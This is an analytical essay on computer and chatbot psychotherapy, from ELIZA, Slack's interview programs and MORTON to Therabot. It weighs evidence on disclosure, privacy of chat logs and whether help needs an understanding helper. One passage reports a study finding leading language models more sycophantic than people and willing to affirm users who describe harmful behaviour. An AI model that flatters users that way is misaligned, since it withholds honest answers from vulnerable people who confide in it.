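When the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov visited Stanford in 1965, he asked to see Colby's program. He typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home, and the program printed "Tell me about your family." Yershov then confided intimate worries about his wife and children, although he knew he was typing to a machine. The Computer History Museum tells the story in its introduction to the excerpt from McCorduck's memoir. She was among those watching and came away thinking that a human mind and an artificial one had connected.

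Critics expected people to confide less once they understood that the listener was a machine, while proponents thought this was why people would confide. McCorduck argues that people can be more candid with computers because they don't feel judged by them in the ways they do by human doctors. Her example of Yershov is a poor one, because he opened up while several people watched him type, whereas Weizenbaum's secretary sent her one onlooker out of the room. The absence of people who could judge him therefore can't explain Yershov's candor, and nobody knows what he would have told a sympathetic person.

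The claim is both that people disclose more to a computer than to a person and that they do so because the computer does not judge them. "More" can mean that people say more, reveal more sensitive things, or answer more truthfully. A heavy drinker might talk about his drinking for half an hour with a doctor he likes but report only half the bottles he drinks, then type the true number into a computer. Truthfulness is the hardest of these to study because the investigator needs another way to find out what is true.

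### Slack's experiments with talking

Warner Slack tried his first computer interview on a patient in the 1960s, at the University of Wisconsin. In *Cybermedicine* (1998) he recalled that the patient, an older man recovering from a heart attack, laughed at the program's comments and talked back to it aloud, sometimes praising it and sometimes criticising it. Slack was sure the man would never have said such things to a doctor. The man was candid in a sense, but about the program rather than his health.

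That program asked about allergies. According to Slack's 2000 review of the field, *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, patients in a formal study gave it more relevant medical information than they had given their doctors. Few people are ashamed of allergies, so this was probably more because doctors sometimes forget to ask a question, while the program always asked, than because patients felt freer to talk to a machine.

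In the early 1970s Slack and his brother Charles began studying psychotherapy. They hypothesized that people would talk aloud about important matters with no therapist present, that speaking helps more than thinking quietly, and that the relationship with a doctor can sometimes keep patients from speaking frankly.

In *Talking to a computer about emotional problems*, Slack and Slack (1977) gave 32 people two structured interviews each, one with a doctor and one with a computer. At the computer, they read questions on a screen and answered on a keyboard. Once the program had identified the topics that mattered, it asked them to talk about these into a microphone. The program could detect only whether there was sound, not what they said, and used this to choose words of encouragement.

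People talked easily to this device, and raters found what they said personally relevant. However, they spoke more words to the doctors, and some of the content ratings were also higher with the doctors. The result supports the first hypothesis, since people will talk to a machine that can't understand them. It goes against the simple claim that people say more to a machine, and it doesn't show whether they were more truthful with one.

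The brothers and their colleagues later called the method "computer-assisted soliloquy". In the study of that name (Slack, Porter and colleagues, 1990), people talked into the microphone about things that made them anxious and then about relaxation. Their heart rates and anxiety scores fell significantly from beginning to end, but an interview that finishes with relaxation might well have this effect whoever conducts it. Slack's review also reports that talking aloud to the computer lowered both measures more than thinking quietly did. This comparison is more useful and supports the second hypothesis, but it doesn't test a computer against a doctor.

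### Drinking, sex and suicide

If people hold back because they fear judgement, a computer should help most with subjects they find shameful. By the 1980s some psychiatrists considered this established. Mark Schwartz, who ran a newsletter on computers in psychiatry, told Tangorra for *The Personal Computer as Therapist* that people who won't talk to a clinician will very often answer a computer's questions.

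*Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977) was one of the more careful early tests. Thirty-six men on their first visits to an alcohol clinic each had three interviews, two with different psychiatrists and one with a computer, covering 72 set items about their drinking and symptoms. The computer and the psychiatrists agreed fairly well, and their estimated error rates were very similar, so the computer was about as accurate overall as a psychiatrist. Slack cites the same study as showing that patients found it easier to report high levels of drinking to the computer. They could have been franker about drinking without making the computer more accurate overall, because many of the 72 items were probably not embarrassing. The higher figures may well be nearer the truth, since people being treated for alcohol problems have more reason to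 understate their drinking than to exaggerate it, but being higher doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

Slack also lists studies in which patients were more likely to tell a computer about impotence, being fired or attempting suicide. Greist's suicidal patients preferred his computer interview to a therapist's. In another study, a computer interview with potential blood donors identified more HIV-related risk factors than the Red Cross's usual questionnaire and interviews. Donors had little apparent reason to invent risk factors, so this is some evidence that they were more truthful with the computer. But a paper questionnaire doesn't judge anybody either, which suggests that some of the gain came from how the computer asked the questions. Slack acknowledges exceptions, including a 1983 comparison of ways to ask about alcohol, drugs and tobacco.

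None of these studies isolates the cause, because a computer interview differs from a doctor's in wording, pace and thoroughness as well as in who is listening. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, addressed this with an animated interviewer called Ellie. They told some participants that Ellie ran automatically and others that a person was operating it. Those who thought it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing and less effort to make a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Since only the belief about the listener varied, this is good evidence that people speak more freely because they believe they are talking to a machine. However, this evidence concerns willingness to disclose, and the researchers did not check anyone's answers against the facts.

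### What people tell chatbots now

Current users give the same explanation as the early proponents. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, one participant had withheld information from his therapist and said of ChatGPT, "I know it wouldn't judge me." Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with a chatbot than with a therapist or family doctor. Both were well placed to make the comparison, and both reported being more open with a chatbot about sensitive subjects. But all the participants had chosen to use a language model for their mental health, and such a study is unlikely to include people who tried one and found that they had nothing to say to it.

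A third participant said that typing was sometimes easier than speaking, because you can get into a flow without having the exact words ready. This benefit has nothing to do with being judged, and a patient could also get it by writing to a human therapist. Some of what people credit to the machine may therefore come from typing.

The participant who raised sexual anxiety also expected "honest answers" from a listener that would not judge. But a Stanford study of 11 leading models, reported by The Next Web (2026), found them 49 per cent more sycophantic than people and willing to affirm users who described harmful behaviour. Someone who confesses to such a model is not reproached, but may not get an honest answer.

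Not everyone speaks more freely to a machine. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes a language model's interviews with 15 people. Five felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or evaluated. Some participants gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to engage a human listener. With a machine, people are less afraid of being judged, so they hide less, but they also feel less need to be understood or polite, so they explain less. This may be why the people in the Slacks' experiment talked easily to the computer but said more to the doctors.

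People do not necessarily choose different subjects when they talk to a machine. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites controlled comparisons that found no significant difference in the spread of topics whether people disclosed to a person, a humanoid robot or a voice-only device. According to The Next Web, though, 23 per cent of people under 30 say they have confided in a chatbot before telling a person.

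### Does confiding in a chatbot make people worse off?

Proponents valued candour because they expected it to help. People who open up to other people tend to have higher well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, found the reverse among some users of Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults, asked how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots, and scored their well-being from six questions.

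Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's news report on the paper, states that participants who were more willing to share sensitive information tended to have lower well-being. The paper's result is narrower. Among people who used the chatbots mainly for entertainment, information or curiosity, more disclosure went with very slightly higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.08). Among those who named companionship as their main use, it went with lower well-being, with a slope of about −0.30 (the 0.08 plus an interaction term of −0.38).

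The finding depends on a small group and on one way of identifying it. Only 11.8 per cent of the sample, about 133 people, named companionship. The researchers also tried a wider definition, which counted anyone who described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". This included about half the sample, and the extra term shrank to −0.11, which was not statistically significant.

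Even within that group, the correlation doesn't show that disclosure lowers well-being. A man whose marriage has just ended might be miserable, have empty evenings, and tell a chatbot things he can't tell his friends. A survey would record high disclosure and low well-being, but the divorce could have caused both. His misery could also have come first and led him to confide. Or confiding could have hurt him, if the chatbot responded badly or if the conversation replaced a call to his brother. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causes.

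Some details of the study make the first two explanations quite plausible. People with fewer close friends and relatives disclosed more to chatbots. The well-being score includes questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few friends will tend to score low whatever the chatbot does. The model behind the disclosure result did not adjust for the size of people's social networks. In the chat histories that 237 participants donated, the conversations with the most disclosure were largely about emotional distress, and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. Most people probably had these troubles before they talked to the chatbot about them.

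Measuring the same people twice helps to establish the order of events. *Living with AI Companions*, a 2026 study, did this and found that earlier disclosure did not predict later well-being after it adjusted for how people had felt at the start (−0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.05). People who disclosed more at the second survey were spending less time with others in person, but both were measured at the same time, so it is unclear which came first.

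Experiments can provide better evidence. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) randomly told 98 people that they would be chatting with either a person or a chatbot, though it was always a person. Talking about emotions helped people more than talking about facts, and it helped about as much whether they believed they were talking to a person or a chatbot. This is decent evidence that confiding in a supposed machine isn't harmful in itself. But the study covered only one conversation, and the worry about companion apps concerns months of conversations.

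### Who else can read the conversation

People can feel unobserved even when others will read what they say. One participant in the bot-led interviews called the exchange "more anonymous", although researchers later read the transcripts and quoted from them.

In his 1976 review, McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the US Defense Department funded speech-recognition research so that it could snoop on telephone calls. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having said so, but he thought that large organisations such as the government would use speech recognition for snooping if it ever worked. He cited a newspaper report that the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted virtually all cable and telex messages leaving the country and sorted them by computer. He believed the NSA spared telephone calls only because computers could not yet recognise speech.

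He was right about this. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had been converting recorded calls into searchable text for years. Chatbot users, however, type their secrets directly into a company's computers, so nobody has to intercept anything.

Courts and prosecutors have already made use of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. In October 2025 federal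 prosecutors quoted a man's messages to ChatGPT in an affidavit accusing him of starting a fire near Los Angeles. In one, he wrote about how liberated he had felt after burning a Bible.

Since 1996, American federal courts have treated what a patient tells a psychotherapist as generally privileged, which means a court can't demand it as evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack this protection and that he thought they should have it.

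Company staff may read conversations too. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm other people, human reviewers read the conversation and may refer it to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Confidentiality in therapy has a similar exception, since many American states require or allow therapists to act when a patient threatens somebody. But a therapist normally explains this at the outset, while a chatbot user may never read the company's policy.

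These are lawsuits, prosecutions and published policies, not the secret bulk collection that Weizenbaum described. They still weaken the case for candour, because people were supposed to speak freely to a machine when no other person was listening, and now someone might be. Colby's reply to the charge of deception doesn't help here, since a woman who tells a program about an affair may know it is a program and still be wrong about who might read what she typed.

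Slack listed breach of privacy among the real risks of medical computing, and his guidelines required that only the user and people the user had authorised have access to what was said. His talking program could record a message for the doctor if the patient chose to leave one. Anyone who cites his results in favour of today's chatbots should check whether those chatbots offer the same control.

The interview chatbot in *Disclose with Care* (2026) lets people say what they like, then points out sensitive passages so that they can edit them. People can speak freely first and think about privacy later, but editing protects them only if the original text is deleted.

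## Whether help requires a helper who understands

Weizenbaum had another objection, which would apply even if every user knew what the program was and nobody else could read the conversation. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote that he had thought one person could help another cope with emotional problems only if the helper took part in the other's experience of those problems and came to understand them, largely through "his own empathic recognition of them". He had never imagined that even one practising psychiatrist would want "pure technique" to replace this part of therapy. Knud Fjeldsted, who sold a copy of ELIZA to Danish computer owners in the 1980s, reprinted the passage in his manual.

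Colby, the psychiatrist, did think that a therapist's technique is what helps the patient. In their 1966 paper, he and his co-authors described a therapist as "an information processor and decision maker" who follows rough rules about what to say when. Three decades later, Colby traced talking therapy back to Socrates, who held that charms cure the soul and that "these charms are fair words". A charm works if someone says it correctly, whatever the speaker feels.

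Other proponents claimed less. Albert Ellis, a leading figure in cognitive therapy, told Tangorra that a computer could teach people to replace "I must do well" with "I prefer to do well", but he called computers "a waste" for other kinds of therapy. This gives a narrower premise that is easier to test: a teachable technique relieves some problems, no matter who or what teaches it.

### What each side should expect from a trial

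Weizenbaum considered empathy necessary for help. If he was right, people who use a program that understands nothing should end up no better than similar people who got the same attention but no therapy. One good trial could refute his claim. On a milder version of his view, a program may do some good, but a person who understands should help more with the same technique.

If technique is what helps people, a program and a person should be equally helpful when they use the same technique. Most of the benefit should also disappear when people get the same attention without the technique.

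Perhaps patients need to feel understood, whether or not anyone understands them. If so, those who feel most understood should improve most, and a program could help patients by making them feel understood.

In the evidence above, help means a lower score on a symptom questionnaire. Weizenbaum wrote of learning to cope, and he could have replied that people sometimes feel better without having learned anything about their lives. The trials can't rule this out, because nearly all of them measure symptoms.

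### MORTON, session by session

MORTON, the CBT program that Greist worked on, was Paulette Selmi's doctoral project. In *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression*, Selmi, Klein and colleagues (1982) called mental health care "pretechnological" because one highly trained craftsman does the whole job, from first interview to last session. They used "technology" to mean better tools that let less skilled workers do such a job, a view of therapy that Weizenbaum would probably have strongly disliked.

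Selmi and colleagues gave up free conversation mainly for practical reasons. Citing Colby's own 1966 paper, they wrote that almost everyone who tried his free-typing programs felt annoyed or frustrated, because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions. Such programs also took years to write. Their software, an interview-writing system that Warner Slack had helped to develop, accepted typed sentences but could not interpret long ones. Most of CBT, which had a published manual, could be delivered as text and multiple-choice questions.

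A therapist usually gave CBT for depression in 20 sessions over 12 weeks. MORTON took six to eight sessions over six weeks, each lasting 40 to 50 minutes:

1. In the first session the program gives its name, addresses the patient by first name, and asks about their main complaints and what they expect from therapy. The answers determine the first homework assignment.
2. The patient fills in the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. They repeat it every week.
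3. The program explains the theory behind the treatment. Thoughts cause moods, the thoughts of depressed people are negative, and those thoughts are almost always distorted. Multiple-choice questions check whether the patient has followed, and each answer gets feedback.
4. The second session opens with an agenda and a new depression score, which the program compares with the previous week's. Patient and program then go over the homework, and another quiz and a new assignment follow.
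5. The third session introduces automatic thoughts, the quick judgements that come before a drop in mood. For homework, the patient writes down situations that set off feelings of depression.
6. Later sessions teach the patient to name the distortion in a thought and work out a rational reply to it. The last one covers what to do if depression returns.

The program did not need to understand a patient to test his grasp of the theory, as a sample from the second session shows. An employee whose boss is yelling at him thinks, "That guy has got the nerve!" A patient called John has to choose how the employee will feel, and he picks "depressed". The program replies that the employee would be angry, and asks John whether he can see that different thoughts about the same situation produce different feelings. Anyone who chose "depressed" would get the same correction.

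Selmi's team also saw a use for therapy programs in research, because a program gives every patient the same treatment and so gives an experimenter more control over the personal side of therapy, which many thought important. *The Inhuman Computer / the Too-Human Psychotherapist* likewise suggested that work on such programs could help therapists re-evaluate therapy between people.

### The 1990 trial

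Selmi, Greist and three colleagues published their results as *Computer-administered cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*. They recruited 36 volunteers with major or minor depression through a newspaper and randomly assigned 12 to the program, 12 to a therapist and 12 to a waiting list. Both treatments lasted six sessions. The average Beck scores were:

| Group | Before | After treatment | Two months later |
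|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 21.4 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| Therapist | 23.2 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Waiting list | 22.9 | 18.5 | 20.7 |

Researchers often express such gaps as an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At follow-up, the computer group scored 1.47 standard deviations below the waiting list, and the therapist group 1.25 below it. The other measures, including a standard clinical rating scale, showed similar results. Very few patients dropped out, although the therapist group's averages are only possible with 11 people, so one patient's scores seem to be missing.

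This is strong evidence against Weizenbaum's premise, taken literally. MORTON had no empathy and didn't take part in anyone's experience, yet people who used it improved much more than people on the waiting list. Those on the list were also offered more support than is usual for such a group. Under the 1982 plan, they could have up to two hours of supportive talk with a therapist if they needed it, and according to Psychiatric Times, they could get treatment if they began to deteriorate.

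More people in the therapist group than in the computer group felt that their therapist understood them, and more said they had learned ways of dealing with other people. But their depression scores were no better. If feeling understood were the main reason therapy helps, the therapist group should have improved more.

But a trial this small could easily have missed a real advantage on either side. At follow-up, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in average scores ran from about 8 Beck points in the computer's favour to about 4 in the therapist's, and a difference of either size would matter to a patient. The therapist was an advanced graduate student who was meant to follow a protocol similar to the computer's. Holding the technique constant was the right way to isolate the effect of the helper. MORTON did about as well as a trainee working from a similar script, but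 the trial did not test it against an experienced therapist free to respond as she saw fit.

### An outside test of Overcoming Depression

Colby's own program, which kept a space for free typing alongside its written lessons, did worse when others tested it. In *Use of Computer-Administered Cognitive-Behavior Therapy with Depressed Inpatients*, Bowers, Stuart and colleagues (1993) compared it with a therapist and with ordinary ward care at a hospital in Iowa. All the patients took antidepressants. The computer group lost five people, three of whom did not want to work with a computer, and its results come from only six patients, compared with eight in each of the other two groups.

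On the clinical rating scale, average scores fell from 20.3 to 6.2 with the therapist, from 21.1 to 9.3 with ward care alone, and from 23.2 to 13.3 with Colby's program. By the researchers' criteria, four of the therapist's patients recovered fully, compared with one on ward care alone and none in the computer group. The program appears to have added no benefit to ward care.

The two treatments differed in more than the helper, so this result doesn't clearly support Weizenbaum. The therapist's patients had practical assignments, while the computer's patients had only a printout of each session to read over. Someone who believes in technique could say that Colby's program failed because it delivered too little of it. The patients were also much more depressed than Selmi's volunteers, so the two trials don't show whether structured lessons work better than conversation. With only six people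 in the group, the trial shows little more than that the program was sold before there was enough evidence for it.

### Keeping the technique, or keeping the attention

Phobias make a better test because the main technique, exposure therapy, is simple to state. Patients face what they fear, in planned steps, until the fear subsides. In *Therapist contact and outcome of self-exposure treatment for phobias* (Ghosh, Marks and Carr, 1988), patients planned their exposure with a psychiatrist, a computer or a self-help book. Of the 84 who started, 71 finished. All three groups improved by similar amounts and kept their gains at six months. Patients rated the psychiatrist as more tolerant, understanding and reliable than the computer or the book.

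The book is the more telling comparison. Patients in the computer group also saw a therapist briefly at each session, and their total contact came to nearly five hours, about the same as in the psychiatrist's group. Readers of the book had an hour and a half of contact and did as well as the psychiatrist's patients, even though a book can't form any impression of its reader, not even a mistaken one.

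A later trial of about 90 people with phobias or panic tested the other prediction, that attention without technique achieves little. Marks, Kenwright and colleagues (2004), in *Saving clinicians' time by delegating routine aspects of therapy to a computer*, compared exposure guided mostly by a computer, exposure guided by a clinician, and relaxation exercises. Among patients who completed treatment, self-ratings of their main problem fell during treatment from 7.2 to 3.9 with the computer and from 7.3 to 3.6 with the clinician, but only from 7.1 to 6.4 with relaxation. The computer and relaxation groups each had about 76 minutes of a clinician's time, so the difference between their results came from what the patients practised.

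However, 43 per cent of the computer group dropped out, against 24 per cent of the clinician group and 6 per cent of the relaxation group. The computer and clinician groups still did equally well in an analysis that counted the dropouts, but a treatment that so many people quit is failing them in some way, even if its average result matches the clinician's.

Greist told Psychiatric Times in 1997 that his computer program for obsessive-compulsive disorder helped at least as much as medication but "substantially less than the very best behavior therapists". He and his colleagues later confirmed the gap in *Behavior therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder guided by a computer or by a clinician compared with relaxation as a control* (2002), a ten-week trial with 218 patients. Symptoms fell by 8.0 points on a 40-point scale with a clinician, 5.6 with the computer and 1.7 with relaxation. This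 result is consistent with the milder version of Weizenbaum's claim, but it may also be that clinicians are better at getting frightened people to do the exercises.

### Why a little human contact helps

Computer therapy works better when a person also checks in on the patient, so technique isn't everything. Wright, Owen and Richards (2019), in *Computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy for depression*, pooled 40 trials and found an average effect size of 0.67 for programs that came with some support from a clinician or another person, compared with 0.24 for programs that people used alone.

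Two British trials of one program, Beating the Blues, suggest the same conclusion. In the first, Proudfoot and colleagues (2003) had patients use it in their doctor's surgery, where a nurse spent up to five minutes with them before and after each session. After treatment their average Beck score was 12.0, against 18.4 for patients who had only their doctor's usual care. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the program. An independent team then ran a larger trial, REEACT, with 691 patients, most of whom used Beating the Blues or another program away from the surgery, with brief support by telephone. National Elf Service's *Computerised CBT for depression is no better than usual GP care* gives the result in its title. At four months about half of each computer group was still depressed, as was 44 per cent of the usual-care group. The typical patient assigned to a program had completed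 one or two sessions.

That last figure suggests that human contact helped by getting people to do the exercises, since they are more likely to do them if somebody expects it. *Internet treatment for depression* (Titov and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the supporter needs clinical skill. Some participants had weekly contact with a clinician, and others with a technician who could encourage them but was not allowed to give clinical advice. Both spent about an hour per person over the course. The two groups improved equally, and both did much better than people still waiting for treatment.

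The human contribution is real, but it looks smaller and more ordinary than the one Weizenbaum described. A technician who asks whether you have done lesson three has not shared your experience of despair. He may still care whether you finish, and that may help, but none of these trials separated the effect of being cared about from the effect of being reminded.

### Why beating a waiting list is not matching a therapist

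Most trials with favourable results for therapy programs compare them with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would improve anyway. A waiting list controls for that improvement, but not for the effects of hope, attention or the satisfaction of doing something about the problem. It may also hold people back, since someone promised treatment in two months has a reason to put off other steps. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa et al., 2014) compared trials with different control groups and found signs of this. A nocebo is a sham treatment that makes people worse because of what they expect from it.

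Suppose depression scores fall by six points among people using a program and by three among people on a waiting list, so the program's effect is three points. A therapist might have lowered the same people's scores by six points, or ten. The trial can't show how a therapist would have done, because nobody in it saw one. Borrowing a figure from another trial could mislead, because the patients there may have been sicker or the control group less discouraging than a waiting list.

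Adding a therapist group helps only if the trial is big enough. A trial can fail to show a difference between two treatments simply because the groups are small, as in the 1990 trial. To have a good chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, a trial needs roughly 400 people in each group. Researchers who want to show that a program is as good as a therapist should also run a non-inferiority trial, in which they state beforehand how much worse the program could be and still count as equivalent for practical purposes.

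One such trial enrolled 154 depressed patients at two American university clinics. Half had up to 20 full sessions of CBT. The rest used a program called Good Days Ahead and saw a therapist for about a third of the usual time. About 80 per cent of each group completed the 16 weeks, and the program group met the standard the researchers had set. The result supports using a program to replace much of a therapist's time, but the trial did not test replacing the therapist entirely, because every patient had one.

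### Therabot

All the programs so far were scripted. Heinz and colleagues (2025), at Dartmouth College, ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies, a language model called Therabot. Heinz told MIT Technology Review that one failed early version, trained on transcripts of real therapy sessions, produced a lot of "hmm-hmms" and "go ons" and told people that their problems stemmed from their relationship with their mother. It imitated a stereotype of a therapist, much as DOCTOR did with "Please go on" and its questions about the family. The team then wrote its own example conversations using methods from CBT, so it was still relying on technique.

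*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* assigned 106 adults to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, and followed both groups until week eight. Participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Those assigned to Therabot used it for more than six hours on average. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, their scores had fallen by 6.1 points at four weeks and 7.9 at eight weeks, compared with 2.6 and 4.2 on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

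The paper reports effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, which many people have compared with the results of human therapy, though the trial had no therapist group. Those figures come from the team's statistical model. Dividing the difference in average improvement between groups by the spread in improvement gives about 0.6, which is still a respectable effect for a month of using an app. Staff read the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed at risk or Therabot gave a poor answer, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot.

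Older and simpler chatbots have done less well. *The therapeutic effectiveness of AI-based chatbots in alleviation of depressive and anxiety symptoms in short-course treatments* (Zhong, Luo and Zhang, 2024) pooled 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants and found effect sizes of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, with no substantial benefit three months later. Selmi's patients, by contrast, were still improving two months after they finished. MORTON taught them something they could keep using, while a chatbot that mainly comforts people may stop helping when they stop using it. This explanation is a guess, but longer follow-up could test it.

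Direct comparisons with therapists are scarcer. Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. For eight weeks, half used a chatbot called Friend every day and half had three one-hour sessions a week with a therapist. Anxiety scores fell by 30 to 35 per cent with the chatbot and by 45 to 50 per cent with the therapists, as the milder version of Weizenbaum's premise predicts. But three hours a week is far more therapy than most patients ever get, and the two groups received different treatments, so the gap can't be attributed to understanding alone.

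MORTON, though older and cruder, provides better evidence than Therabot on whether help requires understanding. Everyone agrees that MORTON understood nothing, so whatever good it did, it did without understanding. The Therabot trial is consistent with either view. If Therabot helps people, a follower of Weizenbaum can answer that a language model does understand them to some degree, and a follower of Colby can answer that it has simply learned the technique very well.

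### What a high alliance score means

Heinz's participants also rated their working alliance with Therabot, and their scores were similar to those outpatients had given human therapists in earlier research. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for Woebot's maker, had made a similar claim in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. Among 36,070 Woebot users, most of whom gave their ratings within days of starting, the average bond score was 3.8 out of 5. Published scores for human therapists were about the same in group CBT and slightly higher in individual therapy.

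The questionnaire has 12 items in three groups. Four are about goals, such as whether patient and therapist agree on what is important to work on. Four are about tasks, such as whether the patient believes they are working on the problem in the right way. A good workbook could score well on several of these. The other four are about the bond, specifically whether the patient feels liked, respected, appreciated and cared about.

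None of the 12 items covers whether the therapist has understood the patient correctly. Even if one did, it would record only the patient's impression, which can be wrong with human therapists too. A patient who agrees that "Woebot cares about me" may hold a false belief, may be playing along, or may mean that the program asks how they are every morning. A high score does show that people find the chatbot pleasant and its approach sensible, which is useful to know because patients who dislike a treatment tend to leave it.

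The score also predicts improvement to some extent. *The alliance in adult psychotherapy* (Flückiger et al., 2018) pooled 295 studies and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome, with almost the same figure for treatment over the internet. Alliance therefore accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in how patients do. Part of the correlation probably arises because people who are getting better think well of whoever is treating them. In both the 1988 and 1990 trials, patients found the human more understanding but did not improve more under human treatment.

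Researchers could test understanding more directly. Psychologists who study empathic accuracy film a conversation, ask one person afterwards what they were thinking and feeling at particular moments, ask the other person to guess, and score how closely the answers match. An experimenter could ask a chatbot and a therapist to guess the same patient's thoughts and feelings, then see whether the more accurate one gets better results. The chatbot might well be more accurate. That would not have satisfied Weizenbaum, who wanted the helper to share in the experience as well as describe it accurately, but the experiment would show whether accurate understanding helps patients at all.

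## Whether a program is better than no therapist

A program can be much worse than a good therapist and still be worth offering to someone who has no therapist. Colby relied heavily on this argument, and it could hold even if Weizenbaum was right about empathy. In McCorduck's account, when Weizenbaum said that humans should be the ones to listen to people's troubles, Colby answered that this was exactly his point, because nobody was available to listen.

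The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people who need treatment get none.
2. A program would leave them somewhat better off than they are now.
3. Offering it would not reduce the human care available to them or to anyone else.
4. So it should be offered.

McCorduck gives two versions of Colby's case. In one, the alternative to the program is no help at all. In the other, it is a state-hospital patient's monthly visit from a therapist. The second version depends much more on the claim that the program takes no human care away, because this patient has visits to lose. The hospital might decide that a patient who can type to a computer every day needs a therapist only twice a year.

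The argument also depends on how the program is offered. If a company lets an adult use a program in her own time, it is usually enough to justify this that she has no better help and the program does some good. But if a health service gives her the program and takes her off the waiting list for a therapist, the program has replaced human care, and the argument no longer supports the decision.

### Several hundred patients an hour

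Colby and colleagues wrote in 1966 that their program needed more work before clinical use, but that if it proved beneficial, it could go to hospitals and psychiatric centres that were short of therapists. A therapist sees one patient at a time, but they expected a time-shared computer to handle several hundred an hour, because it could answer one patient while others were typing. The MIT system that ran ELIZA could serve about thirty people at once, so handling several hundred would have required a machine with roughly ten times that capacity. They predicted that the therapist who helped to run such a system would become "a much more efficient man", in a passage quoted in The New Yorker's *TALKING TO OURSELVES* (2023).

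Later systems easily passed that figure. Woebot had 50,000 users within five days of its launch, and Darcy told 99% Invisible that on its first day it had more conversations than a therapist could have in a lifetime. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classed 1.9 per cent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share comes to roughly two million an hour. Capacity is no longer the obstacle, but the 1966 proposal depended on whether people got better, which message counts don't measure.

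In January 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined how the public might use such a system. His essay "In Praise of Robots", which Computers and People (1975) reprinted that May, is mostly about machines in space and on the sea floor, but it includes ELIZA's published sample conversation. Sagan called the conversation remarkable and conceded that many others were much less striking. He thought no existing program was good enough for psychiatric use, but added that the same was true of some human therapists. He pictured a network of terminals, "something like arrays of large telephone booths", where people could talk to an "attentive, tested" psychotherapist for a few dollars a session. He thought the most important problem still to solve was probably how to keep the conversations confidential.

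Phones have made the booths unnecessary, and anyone can use ChatGPT for free. Sagan's conditions have been met less well. OpenAI did not test ChatGPT in a clinical trial before people began using it as a therapist, and courts and company staff can read what users type.

### Therapy as a craft

By the 1980s proponents also argued from cost. Selmi and colleagues warned that a field without labour-saving technology becomes more expensive. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol had explained why, using musicians as his example. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with other people's, or they will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same applies to therapy, because an hour of it still takes an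 hour of a therapist's time.

Selmi's team wrote that society could accept the rising cost, develop technology for treatment, or experiment with radically different ways of meeting the need. They chose technology. Technicians could monitor routine treatment, patients could use the program at any hour, and therapists would have more time for difficult cases.

The Good Days Ahead trial gives this some support, because the program saved about two thirds of a therapist's usual time. One therapist could therefore treat about three times as many people. But people waiting for treatment would benefit only if the therapist kept her job and used the freed hours to see new patients. Her employer could instead treat the same number of patients and dismiss two out of three therapists.

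The paper rejected higher spending in a few lines, arguing that patients and insurers were unlikely to afford or accept it. That judgement concerned the United States around 1980, and other countries have chosen differently. In 2008 England's National Health Service (NHS) began training thousands of extra therapists to give short talking treatments, mainly CBT, and more than a million people a year now start treatment through that programme.

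Other ways of providing human help have also worked. In a randomised trial of 573 patients in Zimbabwe, Chibanda and colleagues (2016) had lay health workers give a short problem-solving treatment on benches at local clinics. Six months later, treated patients averaged 3.8 on a 14-point symptom scale, compared with 8.9 for those who received an improved version of usual care. A lay worker costs far less than a psychiatrist and may have lived through troubles like her patient's, which is close to what Weizenbaum wanted.

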